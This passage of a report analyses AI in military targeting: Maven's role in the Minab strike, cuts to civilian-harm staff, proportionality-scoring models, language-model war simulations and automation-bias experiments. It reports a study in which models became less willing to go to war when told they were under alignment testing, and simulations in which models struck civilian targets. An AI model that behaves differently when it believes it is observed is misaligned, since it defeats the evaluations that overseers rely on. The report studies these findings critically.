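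The two explanations are compatible. An outdated record was the source of the error, and misplaced trust in the software may help explain why nobody caught it. Palantir can be right that Maven worked as designed even if its users believed it performed a check that it didn't. In that case the fault lies partly with whoever trained the users and assigned responsibility for finding old data. The new functions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't prove that Palantir was to blame, since companies often improve a product after an accident.

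The strike might have happened without Maven, because the stale record existed before the war and would also have misled a planner using a paper file. Without the software, though, staff would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets in the time available, so they might have attacked fewer sites or started with the ones they knew best. Lawfare argues that the underlying problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it involves AI. But the process is hard to separate completely from the tool, because the tool allows it to run much faster.

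The new checking functions could help, but false alarms may limit their usefulness. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 8 of those 10 together with a tenth of the 990 correct ones. Reviewers then have 107 targets to check (8 + 99) instead of 1,000, but only about one in 13 of those flagged is actually wrong. Commanders in a hurry who had found most such alerts to be false might bypass them, as they bypassed the earlier warnings. The software would also miss evidence in systems it cannot access, such as the tool that held the analyst's note.

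Using AI in this way has long had supporters. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* argued that debates about the dangers of autonomous weapons addressed only half of a military's responsibility to protect civilians.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the Minab strike. He is very likely right, but that is little evidence of how good the decision was. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. An officer who approves a target from a file that lists a school as a naval building cannot correct the file unless it shows how old its information is or someone looks at the site again.

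### The Pentagon's civilian harm reforms and their reduction

The Pentagon had set up an organisation that might have checked again, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In 2022, after years of pressure from journalists and groups such as Airwars, the Pentagon launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Airwars says the plan aimed to reduce civilian deaths in future conflicts and improve the review of reported harm. Late that year Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Center, which opened in 2023. Its staff's work included updating the no-strike lists.

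*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) draws on an unreleased Pentagon report about the centre. The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and was on course to become fully operational that year. It had given basic training in reducing civilian harm to 212 people from military commands and other agencies. By the end of 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, nine staff remained. The centre had also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and begun developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

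According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, cuts also reduced the civilian harm team at Central Command, which is responsible for operations in Iran, from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until the cuts forced him out, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped work on no-strike lists. An up-to-date list would have been the most direct protection for the school. But Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date while he worked there, and the 2019 note had gone unused throughout the centre's best-staffed years. The cuts removed a chance to find the error, though it is uncertain whether a full team would have checked the Minab site before February 2026.

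An AI assistant could speed up assessments, for example by sorting reports or matching them to strike logs. But the main problem with the coalition's assessments in Iraq and Syria was a lack of evidence, which faster processing would not fix. The records database is gone, so an assistant may also have less to search. Officials told Turse that the nine remaining staff cannot investigate major incidents such as Minab.

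US officials still account for some civilian deaths. In a report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two US attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

### An inquiry without published results

Within a week of the Minab strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of battle damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts would normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said both could have gone ahead.

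The sources also suggest a political motive. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment by the DIA had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The government later fired the agency's director. If that experience discouraged leaders from ordering another review, the harm went beyond one case, because commanders use such reviews to learn which parts of their targeting data are wrong.

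The independent investigator submitted findings in April, but Central Command held on to them. According to the US official, the command needed to look further into failures that went back years. It restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and given details in less than a month. The Minab inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October 2026, almost eight months after the strike.

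Larry Lewis has long criticised the Pentagon for not comparing its casualty estimates with the results of strikes, and the same criticism applies to Maven. To find out whether the system makes errors more or less common, the military would have to record which strikes used it and what it recommended, then check a random sample of those strikes on the ground. Neither Palantir's claim nor its critics' suspicion can be tested properly in Somalia because records are missing. In Iran, Maven supported almost every strike, which leaves few others for comparison. The military would therefore need to measure the error rate directly, beginning with how many of the first day's 1,000 targets matched their descriptions in the database.

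## Software and language models that judge proportionality

The systems that militaries reportedly used in Gaza and Iran propose targets or supply estimates, and an officer still has to decide whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Some researchers have built software to make all or part of this judgement. Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands has published several such models with colleagues. Other researchers have tested which targets general-purpose language models attack when they command the forces in a simulated war.

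### Rules for an attack on an enemy's AI system

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) deals with attacks on an unusual target, an enemy's AI system, which an attacker might disable with malware, jamming or a bomb. The model is an ontology, a structured list of concepts and the links between them, with logical rules that a computer can apply. Planners describe the target, the means of attack and any connections to civilian systems. They also enter the duration, spread, severity and likelihood of the effects.

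Maathuis and Cools test the model on an invented example in which a state wants to disable an enemy AI decision support system with malware. The target shares computing infrastructure with civilian services, including platforms that coordinate emergency response. The enemy system has a data quality score of 0.45 because its data is labelled so poorly that civilian and military data are hard to separate. One rule classifies an attack as a collateral damage risk if this score is 0.5 or lower and the attack would cause some collateral damage, so the decision-maker receives an alert. A second rule calls for mitigation if the harm is rated "Severe" and its probability is at least 0.75. In the example, the harm is severe and its probability is 0.81, so the model recommends mitigation, such as delaying the malware until the civilian systems can be temporarily disconnected.

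Maathuis and Cools supply the 0.81 as part of the scenario; the model does not calculate it. They give no derivation for the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. An attack with a 74 percent chance of severe harm would not trigger the second rule, although it is hardly safer than one with a 76 percent chance. A one-in-ten chance of killing 40 people in the building next door would not trigger it either. Read literally, the rule also does not cover harm that a planner has labelled "catastrophic" instead of "Severe", though other rules might. The example shows that the rules work as written, but it provides no evidence that they would produce good advice in a real attack.

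The rules also cover only civilian harm. The ontology can represent military advantage, but neither rule compares it with the harm, so the result is a warning rather than a judgment about proportionality.

### A neural network trained on verdicts

A second model, described in Maathuis and Scharringa's *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, does rate whether an attack is proportionate. It combines a neural network with fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with vague words such as "high". Its inputs are civilian injuries, civilian deaths, damage to civilian objects and military advantage. One of its rules rates an attack as highly disproportionate if injuries are low, deaths are high, civilian objects are damaged and the military advantage is very low.

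In fuzzy logic a number can belong partly to two categories. In an invented example, the expected deaths in an attack count as "medium" to a degree of 0.2 and as "high" to a degree of 0.6, and two rules differ only in which of these categories they require. The model rescales the two degrees to add up to 1, which gives 0.25 and 0.75. If the "medium" rule has a score of 0.4 and the "high" rule a score of 0.8, on a scale where 1 is clearly disproportionate, the result is 0.7 (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8). In the real model, training on example cases determines where "medium" ends and "high" begins.

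The verdicts therefore depend on who labelled the examples. Maathuis and Scharringa write that the training builds on work from 2023, but they don't say how many cases there were or who decided which were disproportionate. They tested four versions of the model. With two possible verdicts, it was right in 72 percent of cases when it left out psychological harm and 64 percent when it included psychological harm. With four verdicts (proportionate and three grades of disproportionate), it was right in 61 percent of cases when it left out psychological harm and 68 percent when it included it.

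"Right" here means that the model agreed with the label. The 72 percent figure is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the test cases were proportionate. If 63 percent were, as in the rule table of a later Maathuis model, a program that always answered "proportionate" would be right 63 percent of the time.

Fuzzy logic represents the vagueness of words such as "high", which is different from uncertainty about the facts. A planner who thinks a garage is probably empty but might hold a family understands the word but doesn't know which number to enter. A model that accepts only one number cannot represent that doubt.

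### A table of 54 verdicts

*System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, a 2026 conference paper by Maathuis, presents the most transparent of the three models. The model rates injuries, deaths and military advantage as low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects as yes or no. A table based on expert judgement gives a verdict for each of the 54 possible combinations. For example, the table classes an attack with low injuries, medium deaths, damage to civilian objects and low military advantage as disproportionate.

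To represent uncertainty, the user sets how likely each input is to be low, medium or high. The model then draws a combination of inputs at random, looks up the verdict in a table, tallies it and repeats this 100 times. When every combination is equally likely, 37.0 percent of attacks are disproportionate if the table includes only physical harm, and 44.4 percent if it also includes psychological harm.

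These percentages come directly from the table, which has 20 disproportionate verdicts out of 54 in the first version and 24 in the second. They do not predict how many real attacks would be disproportionate, since real attacks are not spread evenly across the combinations. The two versions differ because the designer gave them different verdicts. Maathuis reports that the difference is statistically significant, with an extremely small p-value, but a longer simulation would make the p-value even smaller without adding evidence about which version is better.

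Running both versions is nonetheless a good way to handle a disputed choice. *Additional Protocol I* refers to "injury to civilians" without specifying whether that includes psychological injury, and comparing the two versions lets a reader see how much depends on the answer. The designers settled most other questions without showing an alternative.

| Model | Uncertainty it represents | What people settled by choice |
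|---|---|---|
| Maathuis and Cools | Probability and severity of civilian harm, entered by the user | The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Maathuis and Scharringa | Vague boundaries between "low", "medium" and "high" | The verdicts on the training cases |
| Maathuis | Chance variation in the four inputs | The 54 verdicts |

### Language models in a simulated war

A language model has no rule table that a lawyer could read, so researchers study how it behaves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, which newer models have since overtaken. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an invented crisis that began when Oceana launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. On each of 14 days, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes, five each on military targets,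 civilian targets such as hospitals, and dual-use targets such as power stations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

To measure tolerated harm, Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value equal to the average death toll of three of the deadliest matching events in a conflict database. The value is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

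| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value per strike, days 1 to 4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value per strike, days 10 to 14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

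All three models sometimes attacked plainly unlawful targets, and did so more often as the war went on. In the first four days, a strike on a civilian target occurred on 2.5 percent of simulated days, and in the last five, on 25.3 percent. The region made little difference. Such strikes were still a small share of the models' actions, since the six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation.

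The results are better evidence about distinction than about proportionality. The list of actions contained no casualty figures, so a model's choice to bomb a railway station does not show that it would accept the 30 deaths Drinkall later assigned to that action. The casualty values are also sensitive to single events. The three hospital attacks killed 471, 100 and 60 people, so using the median instead of the average would more than halve the value, to 100. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, even though the list includes a weapons factory, and a strike on that kind of target destroyed a neighbourhood in Hawija. Drinkall also did not measure military advantage, so there is nothing to weigh the casualty values against.

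Drinkall presents the numbers as a way to compare models, not as a prediction of real behaviour. Half of the actions offered were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. No human players faced the same choices, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better.

### Tests of newer models

Some later tests cover the rules themselves. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), for example, uses 519 prompts based on US law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, and measures how often models answer accurately or refuse. Questions about what the rules require can have correct answers, but a model that can recite the proportionality rule may still apply it badly.

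*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing real decisions. It tests nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with country names and other identifying details removed. Some scenarios include human shields, dual-use infrastructure or a proportionality problem. Military law experts annotated each scenario, and a model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints its recommendations respected. The leading closed models mostly complied, while recommendations from small models designed for portable hardware broke the law at rates approaching 70 percent. There were fewer violations when models set out their reasoning before making a recommendation.

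A model's good score may depend on signs that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each scenario set five factors to low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. In half the trials, Chupilkin added one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3.

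The added sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This happened mainly because the chance of success and domestic support had less effect. The relative weight of civilian victims rose only slightly on average, and the rise could be due to chance.

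Chupilkin studied decisions to start wars, and "high" civilian casualties could mean a thousand people or a million, so the results do not show how these models would judge a single air strike. But they give a reason to doubt any test of legal compliance that is easy to recognise as a test. Time pressure may also matter. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2's median escalation score was 175 in games with no fixed end and 900 in games with a deadline, on a scale where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war.

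### The objection to numbers and the reply

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) accepts that AI tools can improve commanders' awareness and sometimes help protect civilians. But Dorsey warns that they may reduce proportionality to a computation and displace the legal and ethical reasoning the rule requires. Dorsey sees this as continuing an older habit of turning such judgements into thresholds, such as the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Because AI adds speed and scale, a bad threshold can affect many more attacks.

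The 54-row table records damage to civilian objects only as yes or no, so a broken garden wall and a destroyed water plant count the same. An officer using the table would have no reason to ask how long the district would be without water, because the answer could not change the result.

The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock objects more strongly to software that recommends a verdict than to software that supplies information. A machine learning system bases its recommendation on patterns in past cases, whereas the law requires a commander to judge each attack on its own circumstances. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and weighing them involves a moral judgement about the value of life that Woodcock thinks software cannot make.

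The first of these arguments is not decisive, since commanders also learn from past cases and can miss what is new about the present one. It applies less directly to a rule table, which is not learned from data, although a 54-row table will put many different attacks in the same row. The argument about a common unit is harder to answer. Software can produce a verdict only if someone has already decided, openly or through the training examples, how many deaths a given military gain is worth.

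Designers can reply that it is better to make that decision openly. Maathuis and Cools call their mitigation rule "fully auditable", because anyone reviewing a decision can trace which values triggered it. A lawyer who disagrees with one of the 54 verdicts can point to the row and ask for a change, which is harder when a commander's reasoning is unspoken. Writing the reasoning down also makes mistakes easier to find. In describing the links between the model's parts, Maathuis writes that a higher military advantage pushes the verdict towards "disproportionate", which is the reverse of the law and probably a slip.

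The reply works better for some systems than for others. An audit of the malware example would show that 0.81 exceeded 0.75, but not whether 0.81 was a good estimate or why the threshold was 0.75. A language model has no rule to read, but an auditor could change one fact at a time, as Chupilkin did, to see which facts change the answer. The casualty limits in Gaza give some support to both sides. Officers reportedly applied them without weighing each attack, as Dorsey would fear, but outsiders could criticise the limits because they were explicit numbers.

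### Why nobody can calibrate a verdict of "excessive"

Suppose software forecasts that a strike on a headquarters will kill 12 civilians and also outputs the judgment "not excessive". Investigators can check the forecast by counting the civilians killed, because there is a true number even if their count is incomplete.

Investigators cannot check a verdict on proportionality from the facts alone, even if they know everything about the strike. If they learned that exactly 12 civilians died and that the enemy lost control of its troops for two days, they would still have to decide whether the deaths were excessive for that disruption. The reasonable commander test does not settle the question either, because two reasonable commanders can disagree.

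Developers therefore have to use people's opinions as the correct answers. If software gives an attack a 70 percent chance of being disproportionate, developers can test whether about 70 percent of a panel of lawyers or officers call such attacks disproportionate. This is a kind of calibration, but it measures how well the software predicts the panel's opinions. If the panel splits evenly on a case, a larger panel would measure the split more precisely but would not show which half is right.

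The choice of panel also matters. The Dutch rule at the time of Hawija was far stricter than the reported Israeli limits in Gaza. Software trained on either military's past approvals could predict that military's decisions very accurately, but its judgments would differ from the other's. If a force had been approving unlawful attacks, the software would learn to approve them too, and measuring its accuracy against the force's own decisions would not reveal the problem.

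Some checks are still possible. Almost everyone would agree that destroying a full apartment block to kill one lookout is disproportionate, and software that gets such extreme cases wrong is unfit for use. Investigators can also partly check the forecast of military advantage, for instance by finding out whether the enemy lost control of its troops for the two days forecast. Developers can test for consistency without knowing where the limit should be. If a program approves an attack expected to kill 15 civilians but rejects the same attack when the expected number is 10, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

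## Experiments on proportionality judgements and machine advice

Software that learns from experts' verdicts can only be as consistent as the experts. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) found that officers and scholars who understand the proportionality rule still disagree widely about how many civilian deaths it allows. Other researchers have tested how people respond to machine advice on military decisions. In some experiments people followed wrong advice, and in others they ignored advice that would have helped.

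### How far experts agree

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a four-year study of 289 academic experts in law and the ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. All participants read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

De Wijze and colleagues assessed whether experts converged on similar answers, whether the answers responded to relevant facts, and whether they resisted bias. Unlike ordinary citizens, officers and academics responded appropriately to the relevant facts, but neither group reached reasonable agreement among its members.

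Experts can adjust their judgements to the facts and still disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Suppose one officer would accept 5 civilian deaths to destroy a small arms depot and 10 to destroy a large one, while another would accept 50 and 100. Both double their limit when the military gain increases, but their limits differ by a factor of ten. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the missing element is a coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, and that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

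An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, also found that experts respond to relevant facts. In it, 331 lawyers and legal academics answered questions about targeted killings.

This disagreement limits how much a better casualty estimate can achieve. If one officer's limit is 10 and another's is 100, correcting an estimate from 12 to 15 changes neither decision, and which officer is on duty matters much more. But at Hawija, where the estimate was zero and at least 70 people died, the error was so large that a correct figure could have changed almost any officer's decision.

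The Israeli officers surveyed accepted fewer civilian deaths than the American officers did, but the Israeli military's reported limits were higher. In the campaign against the Islamic State, the US cut-off value for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, while Israeli officers in Gaza in 2023 reportedly had a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. The comparison is loose, because senior leaders set those limits and the Israeli ones followed the attack of 7 October. Still, it suggests that officers' survey answers are a poor guide to what their military will do in a war.

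### Whether a staff would agree more than individuals

A commander planning a strike can consult staff and lawyers, so surveys of individuals may overstate the disagreement in practice. Some of the disagreement in surveys probably arises because the scenarios are short, and two people can read the same description of a target and imagine very different military gains. A conversation would reveal the misunderstanding.

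Combining opinions also reduces random variation. If four officers' answers vary independently, their average varies half as much as a single answer (1/√4). But officers on one staff share training and work from the same intelligence, so their answers are not independent. Averaging also cannot remove a difference between two militaries, because it only brings each staff closer to its own military's typical answer.

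Discussion does not guarantee agreement either. Israeli officials met several times before the 2002 Shehadeh strike and still disagreed about the people in the shacks.

In practice a commander also has to approve or reject a particular strike, which is easier to agree on than a maximum number of deaths. Officers with limits of 20 and 60 would both approve a strike expected to kill 5 civilians and both reject one expected to kill 100. They would disagree only about strikes with estimates from 21 to 60, and how common those are depends on the war. A standing order can make decisions more uniform, as the casualty limits in Gaza presumably did, but the limit it sets may be a bad one.

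The survey therefore does not show how often two complete staffs would reach opposite decisions. To find out, researchers would have to give several staffs the same target file and have them work independently. The results do show that the rule itself leaves much to judgement, and that any agreement between staffs would have to come from other sources, such as orders or shared habits.

De Wijze and colleagues conclude that civilians cannot rely on the proportionality rule for protection, even when the warring parties try to follow it. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would instead judge a military by the process it follows before an attack and by how it investigates harm to civilians afterwards. Outsiders can check these more easily. An inquiry can establish whether anyone studied the photographs of the shacks, even if its members would never agree on how many deaths Shehadeh's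 killing justified. But a military could follow a careful process and still approve a strike that kills hundreds.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the study, doubts that experts can give soldiers practical guidance on these numbers. It turns to virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good decision-maker.

### Nine thousand people and an unreliable adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested machine advice on 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

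After most answers, an adviser made a recommendation and participants could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They in fact chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, so it was wrong about half the time.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a choice between two options about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that matched the advice, they must have changed their answers almost half the time when the advice contradicted them.

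When the adviser was an AI, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer, with a 25 percent chance of doing so. The chance was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

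These figures do not measure automation bias directly, because someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser. The experiment is more useful for showing who follows a machine's advice than how often that advice leads to errors.

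### Officer cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

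The cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

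Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the machine. Advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so 45 percent of all rounds would be roughly nine in ten of those with correct advice. The cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so most of them had presumably chosen the right answer before the algorithm agreed with them, and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

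The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-founded trust, which it would be if the description were true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A military that tells its staff a system is well tested should therefore expect them to follow its advice more often, whether or not the testing was any good.

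West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the public survey took place in 2022, before AI chatbots became widespread, and covered nine countries, so the two groups differed in more than their training.

The experiment may also understate the danger from more accurate software. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An adviser that is wrong half the time gives people many chances to notice its mistakes. Israeli officers reportedly believed that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, which would give them much less reason to look for mistakes.

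The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Staff at US Central Command may have made this kind of error before the Minab strike, if they assumed that Maven would flag old intelligence.

In a second experiment with cadets, a machine's advice had no detectable effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 trainee officers in Australia to play a gunner protecting a patrol. They watched videos of a stranger approaching and could click a mouse to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some videos had labels naming the objects on screen, like those produced by image recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

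Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels could be inaccurate, so some may have ignored them. The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves, unlike an officer who receives a casualty estimate for a building nobody has seen inside. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

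The cadets ignored the labels and made many mistakes that a correct label might have prevented. In the sharper version of one scene, the statistical estimates imply that they decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 percent when he carried a camera.

Distrust of machines has also led to deaths in real operations. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

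### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the study that comes closest to real military targeting decisions. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real AI decision support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The question in the University of Haifa's project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was whether people would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient.

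In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

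Comparing human and machine sources shows which one people prefer, but not how often they would approve a strike that the machine had got wrong. People could trust software slightly less than an analyst and still trust both too much. Extra detail helps officers overcome needless suspicion of the machine when its recommendation is sound, but it might also make a recommendation based on a misread phone signal more convincing.

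These results seem to conflict with the account of the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. Both could be right, because a participant in an experiment has no superior demanding more targets and can take more than 20 seconds to reject a strike. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the result may be the same as automation bias even though no individual is biased.

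### Advice about whose lives to save

A machine's advice can influence moral judgements as well as judgements of fact. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command post with either a humanoid robot or a human as their adviser. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, with 6 million deaths, to one in which all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live, with 4 million deaths.

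After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 62 cadets, 30 changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same with the robot adviser (20 of 41) as with the human one (10 of 21). The adviser then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

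The cadets had no new facts, so the advice seems to have changed how they weighed the lives at stake. But Tossell and colleagues gave every cadet advice, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. The cadets' choice also differs from a proportionality judgement, in which a commander weighs civilian deaths against a military advantage that may or may not save soldiers.

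In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people were similarly willing to defer to an artificial agent on a question of fact. Participants in their simulation had to tell enemy combatants from civilians, and they reversed their judgements when the agent randomly disagreed with them.

### How realistic the tests were

| Study | Participants | Time pressure and stakes | Was the machine sometimes wrong? |
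|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | 7 or 10 seconds per picture, online survey | Yes, about half the time |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | Same task, with a tiny course bonus for taking part | Yes, about half the time |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Videos of about 20 seconds, simulated gun | Yes, some labels were wrong |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Realistic software, hypothetical strikes | The main comparison was between human and AI sources |
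| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Realistic command post, then a written dilemma | The dilemma had no agreed right answer |

No lives were at risk in these experiments, and three of the four military studies in the table used cadets, who have had military training but may never have approved a strike. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at two US war colleges, but the survey measured what shapes their trust in AI. An officer who expresses distrust of AI in a survey might still accept its output when tired.

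The experiments also mostly tested people one at a time, whereas a real strike involves a team. In an older US Army test, described in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), two teams of eight officers planned the same operation, one by hand and one with software. The observers saw no sign that the software encouraged a "cookbook" approach. With only one team using each method, differences between the officers could have hidden the software's effect. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to separate the effect of orders from the bias of individuals.

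### From an exact number to a worse decision

In most of these experiments the machine gave a classification, such as "enemy aircraft". People may treat a numerical estimate of collateral damage differently.

Researchers often measure the influence of numerical advice by how far a person moves towards it:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer thinks a building holds 30 people, sees a software estimate of 12 and settles on 21. The weight of advice is 0.5, because the officer has moved halfway from 30 to 12 ((21 − 30) ÷ (12 − 30)). If the officer had settled on 12, the weight would be 1.

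*Algorithm appreciation* used this measure in six experiments and found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The Israeli personnel did the opposite, perhaps because the tasks were so different. The lay people made numerical estimates about a picture and forecast how popular things would become, while the Israelis decided whether to approve strikes. An officer might therefore be wary of a machine's recommendation to attack but accept its casualty figure without much thought. Neither study tested this combination.

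A number can influence people even when they know it is irrelevant, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment from the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. If officers react the same way, one who sees an estimate of 12 before looking at the evidence will probably end up with a lower figure than one who looks at the evidence first.

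Exact numbers seem to be stronger anchors than round ones. In 2008 the consumer researchers Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy showed people prices for various products and asked them to guess what the products really cost. Their guesses stayed closer to a precise price than to a round one. Janiszewski and Uy proposed that a precise number makes people think in smaller units, so they adjust it in smaller steps. By this reasoning, an officer who doubts an estimate of 12 might raise it to 14, but might raise "about 10" to 20.

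That last step extrapolates from research on shopping to decisions about air strikes. The anchoring experiments tested whether seeing a number shifts people's estimates towards it, and Janiszewski and Uy tested whether an exact number has a stronger effect, but neither involved officers estimating casualties. The West Point experiment showed that military cadets sometimes follow a machine's wrong classification. None of the experiments described here tested the whole sequence, in which an officer trusts a casualty estimate more because it is exact and therefore approves a strike they would otherwise have checked or rejected.

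A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give officers the same target file with an estimate of either "12" or "about 10", together with a photograph suggesting that many more people live in the building. They could then count how many officers in each group noticed the photograph and asked someone to check the building. They could not score the approvals as right or wrong, because experts disagree about how many deaths are excessive.

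## Ways to report uncertainty to a commander

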